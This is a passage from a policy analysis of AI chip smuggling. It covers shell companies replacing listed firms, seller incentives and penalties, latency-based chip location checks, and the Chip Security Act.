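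### When a new company replaces a listed one

BIS added 142 companies and other parties to the Entity List in 2025. Registering a new company can take a few days and cost very little, so a smuggler may be able to replace a listed company faster than BIS can identify the new one.

Several of the cases fit this pattern. ALX Solutions' owners allegedly formed it within weeks of new controls, the Hao Global network carried on under other names after the detention in Atlanta, and Liaw allegedly tried to use a Japanese company to get around Super Micro's hold on Megaspeed. BIS gave the same concern as a reason for the Affiliates Rule.

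This evidence shows that smugglers can replace one company with another, but not how often they do so because of an Entity List addition. The Hao Global network was responding to a detention, and Liaw to a private company's hold. Switching companies can also fail, as it allegedly did for two large orders in the Thai case. BIS listed Megaspeed only in late November 2026, so it is too early to know whether another company has taken over its orders.

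Some companies are also harder to replace than others after BIS lists them. A front company like Janford Realtor consists of little more than a registration and a bank account. Megaspeed has landlords, financing and supplier relationships, and took about two years to build up. Replacing its 136,000 GPUs would take 57 orders the size of the one for 2,400 H100s. Listing a large cloud operator may therefore disrupt supply for longer, although its owners and customers would have more money to spend on a substitute.

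BIS has tried listing addresses as well as company names. In June 2024 it added eight Hong Kong addresses to the Entity List, so that sellers would need a licence to ship to any company using them. This makes it harder for a smuggler to reuse an office, but the smuggler can rent another, and the listing can also affect honest tenants. Even the suspended Affiliates Rule could easily miss a new company with a nominee owner.

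A licence requirement for a whole country, like the one BIS introduced in November 2026, works better when one intermediary company replaces another, because the new company must also apply for a licence. But the requirement burdens honest buyers, and BIS would have to recognise when the same people are behind a new application. BIS says it lacks the investigators to do this.

### What sellers earn and what they risk

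Nvidia's revenue does not depend on smuggling. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 466,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. They would have cost about $14 billion at the $30,500 per GPU that Speedmatrix paid for H100 and H200 servers, and part of that would have gone to server makers. Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2025 alone was about $130 billion, and because its chips were scarce, it could probably have sold many of the smuggled chips to other buyers. This supports its claim that illicit trade is a burden.

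Stricter checks could have led Nvidia to lose Megaspeed, one of its largest customers in the region. The temptation to avoid such checks is greater further down the supply chain, where a sales manager may gain a great deal from one customer the size of Company-1.

To deter a seller, a fine has to outweigh the gain from an illegal sale. The maximum civil penalty is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. David Peters, who leads enforcement at BIS, says this is not enough to deter violators, according to Free Press Journal. Suppose a seller makes a 10 per cent profit on a $100 million order. It would gain $10 million and risk a fine of $200 million, so the sale is worthwhile only if the chance of a maximum fine is below 5 per cent. For large orders, the size of the penalty is therefore less of a problem than the small chance of having to pay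 it, especially when the seller can say that the buyer deceived it.

BIS is willing to impose very large fines. In February 2026 it announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, the statutory maximum, for exporting chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List. That case concerned the exporter's own shipments. A server maker that sold to an apparently lawful buyer in Malaysia is harder to punish, because BIS would have to show that the servers were later diverted and that the seller was responsible.

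Nvidia argues that diversion happens several sales away from it, where it has little control. Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion and that buyers monitored themselves carefully, but in December 2026 he told senators that there were "sources of leakages" along a vast supply chain. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) contrasts the two statements and argues that Nvidia grew by selling to everyone without needing to know where its chips ended up. Nvidia now reports revenue by customers' headquarters instead of billing address, so investors can see more about who is buying, but not where the chips are.

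Attorney General Todd Blanche has defended Nvidia's compliance programme and blamed third parties for diversion, according to Compliance Week's *Blanche defends Nvidia compliance program, blames third parties for chip diversion* (2026). Other US officials have reportedly pointed to gaps in the company's due diligence (Dent, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, 2026).

Nvidia can reasonably argue that it is too far from the final buyer to know who is behind a reseller's small order, but this argument is weaker for the very large orders it helps to negotiate. Nvidia knew Megaspeed, for example, as one of its Cloud Partners.

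Jack Burnham, who also wrote the FDD brief, wants Congress to require sellers to examine customers more closely before goods reach the border. In CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), he describes this as moving enforcement from the airport gate to the factory floor. Such a law would end the advantage sellers now gain from not asking about their customers. But distributors may refuse to name their customers to a manufacturer that could sell to those customers directly, and small buyers may struggle to produce the evidence sellers need. The requirement would probably work best if it were stricter for larger orders.

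### How signal delay can locate a chip

A chip can provide evidence of its location without a satellite receiver. The method measures how long the chip takes to answer a message from a computer at a known address, called a landmark.

The landmark sends the chip an unpredictable random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. The landmark checks the signature to confirm which chip answered, and times the exchange to limit how far away the chip can be. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so the chip can be at most about 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of round-trip time. A cautious inspector can instead use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, in case part of the route uses a faster radio link.

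| Round-trip time | Greatest distance through fibre | Greatest distance at the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | 300 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 26 milliseconds | 2,600 km | 3,900 km |

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. If a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's correctly signed answer in 5 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen, but it could well be across the border in Johor. If the answer takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen, or in Johor on a slow or roundabout connection. The delay therefore sets only a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark. Several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip has to be within the maximum distance from each one.

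A cheater can delay an answer but cannot make it travel faster than light. A relay in Johor would not help, because it would have to pass the random number to the chip in Shenzhen and wait for the signature. The weak point is the chip's secret key, because anyone who extracted it could use a small device in Johor to answer on behalf of a GPU in China. Sites near the border are also harder to verify. A data centre in northern Vietnam may be less than 200 kilometres from China, so without more precise measurements, even a 2-millisecond answer would not rule out a site across the border.

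A GPU in a crate cannot respond to a location check. A chip that doesn't respond could be in storage, broken, disconnected or in China, so an inspector would still have to visit. But with regular checks, an investigator could start with a list of serial numbers that had never responded from Malaysia and ask the company to switch some of those chips on.

As with a physical inspection, a correct location does not reveal who is renting the chip's computing power.

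In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling. Customers choose whether to install it, which may explain how Nvidia's general counsel could say that its products had no "inherent tracking mechanism". Smugglers can leave it out, though it can help honest operators prove where their hardware is. A seller could require the software in its contracts and treat a chip that stops reporting as a reason for a site visit.

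### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of verification. Senators introduced it on 8 May 2025. The House version followed on 15 May, according to the official US Congress record, *Chip Security Act* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 26 March 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The *Chip Security Act* page on the bill-tracking site wtfvote.us lists the vote as 42 to 0.

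The Chip Security Act was still not law on 9 December 2026. The day before, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) had released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. The House had passed an earlier version in July, but both chambers still had to vote on the negotiated text. The official House copy, the US Congress' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), did not yet have a bill number. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the bill includes the Chip Security Act and was on course to pass within days. Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that a House vote was possible that week and that the bill would require Commerce to license remote access to AI chips, which would address the renting that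 location checks cannot detect.

The version the House committee approved in March would give Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips, according to Rehman. The mechanism would have to show reliably, as far as practicable, whether a chip had gone illegally to a destination of concern. Commerce could accept location signals, periodic audits at the buyer's site or, Newsroom America reports, companies' statements about where their chips are.

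That flexibility makes the law easier to comply with but could make it much weaker. Company-1 allegedly misled auditors with false leases and replicas, and a dishonest buyer could easily sign a false statement too. Signed location signals would be much harder to fake. A sensible rule might use these signals for routine checks and reserve inspections for chips that fail to return a signal.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. Fleet Intelligence suggests that the basic measurement is possible. Making it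 work on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners may be trying to defeat it is harder, so the industry can fairly ask for testing first.

The industry also worries about security. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that back doors and kill switches in its chips would give hackers and hostile governments a way to attack them. China's internet regulator had summoned the company days earlier over suspected back doors in the H20, so Nvidia had reason to fear losing foreign customers. But a location check needs only a signed reply and a clock, not a switch that can turn the chip off, and Congress could prohibit such a switch. The software that sends the reply would still need protection, because a flaw in it could affect every chip that uses it.

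Privacy is a more direct objection to location checks. A cloud company may not want an American supplier or the US government to know where all its data centres are and when its machines are running. Commerce could limit the information to whether a chip is in its approved country, which would keep the exact address private. But that would not reveal a transfer between two Malaysian companies, which can also require a licence.

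The March version would apply to chips exported, re-exported or transferred after the requirement took effect. It would not automatically add location checks to GPUs already abroad, including those Megaspeed imported in 2025.
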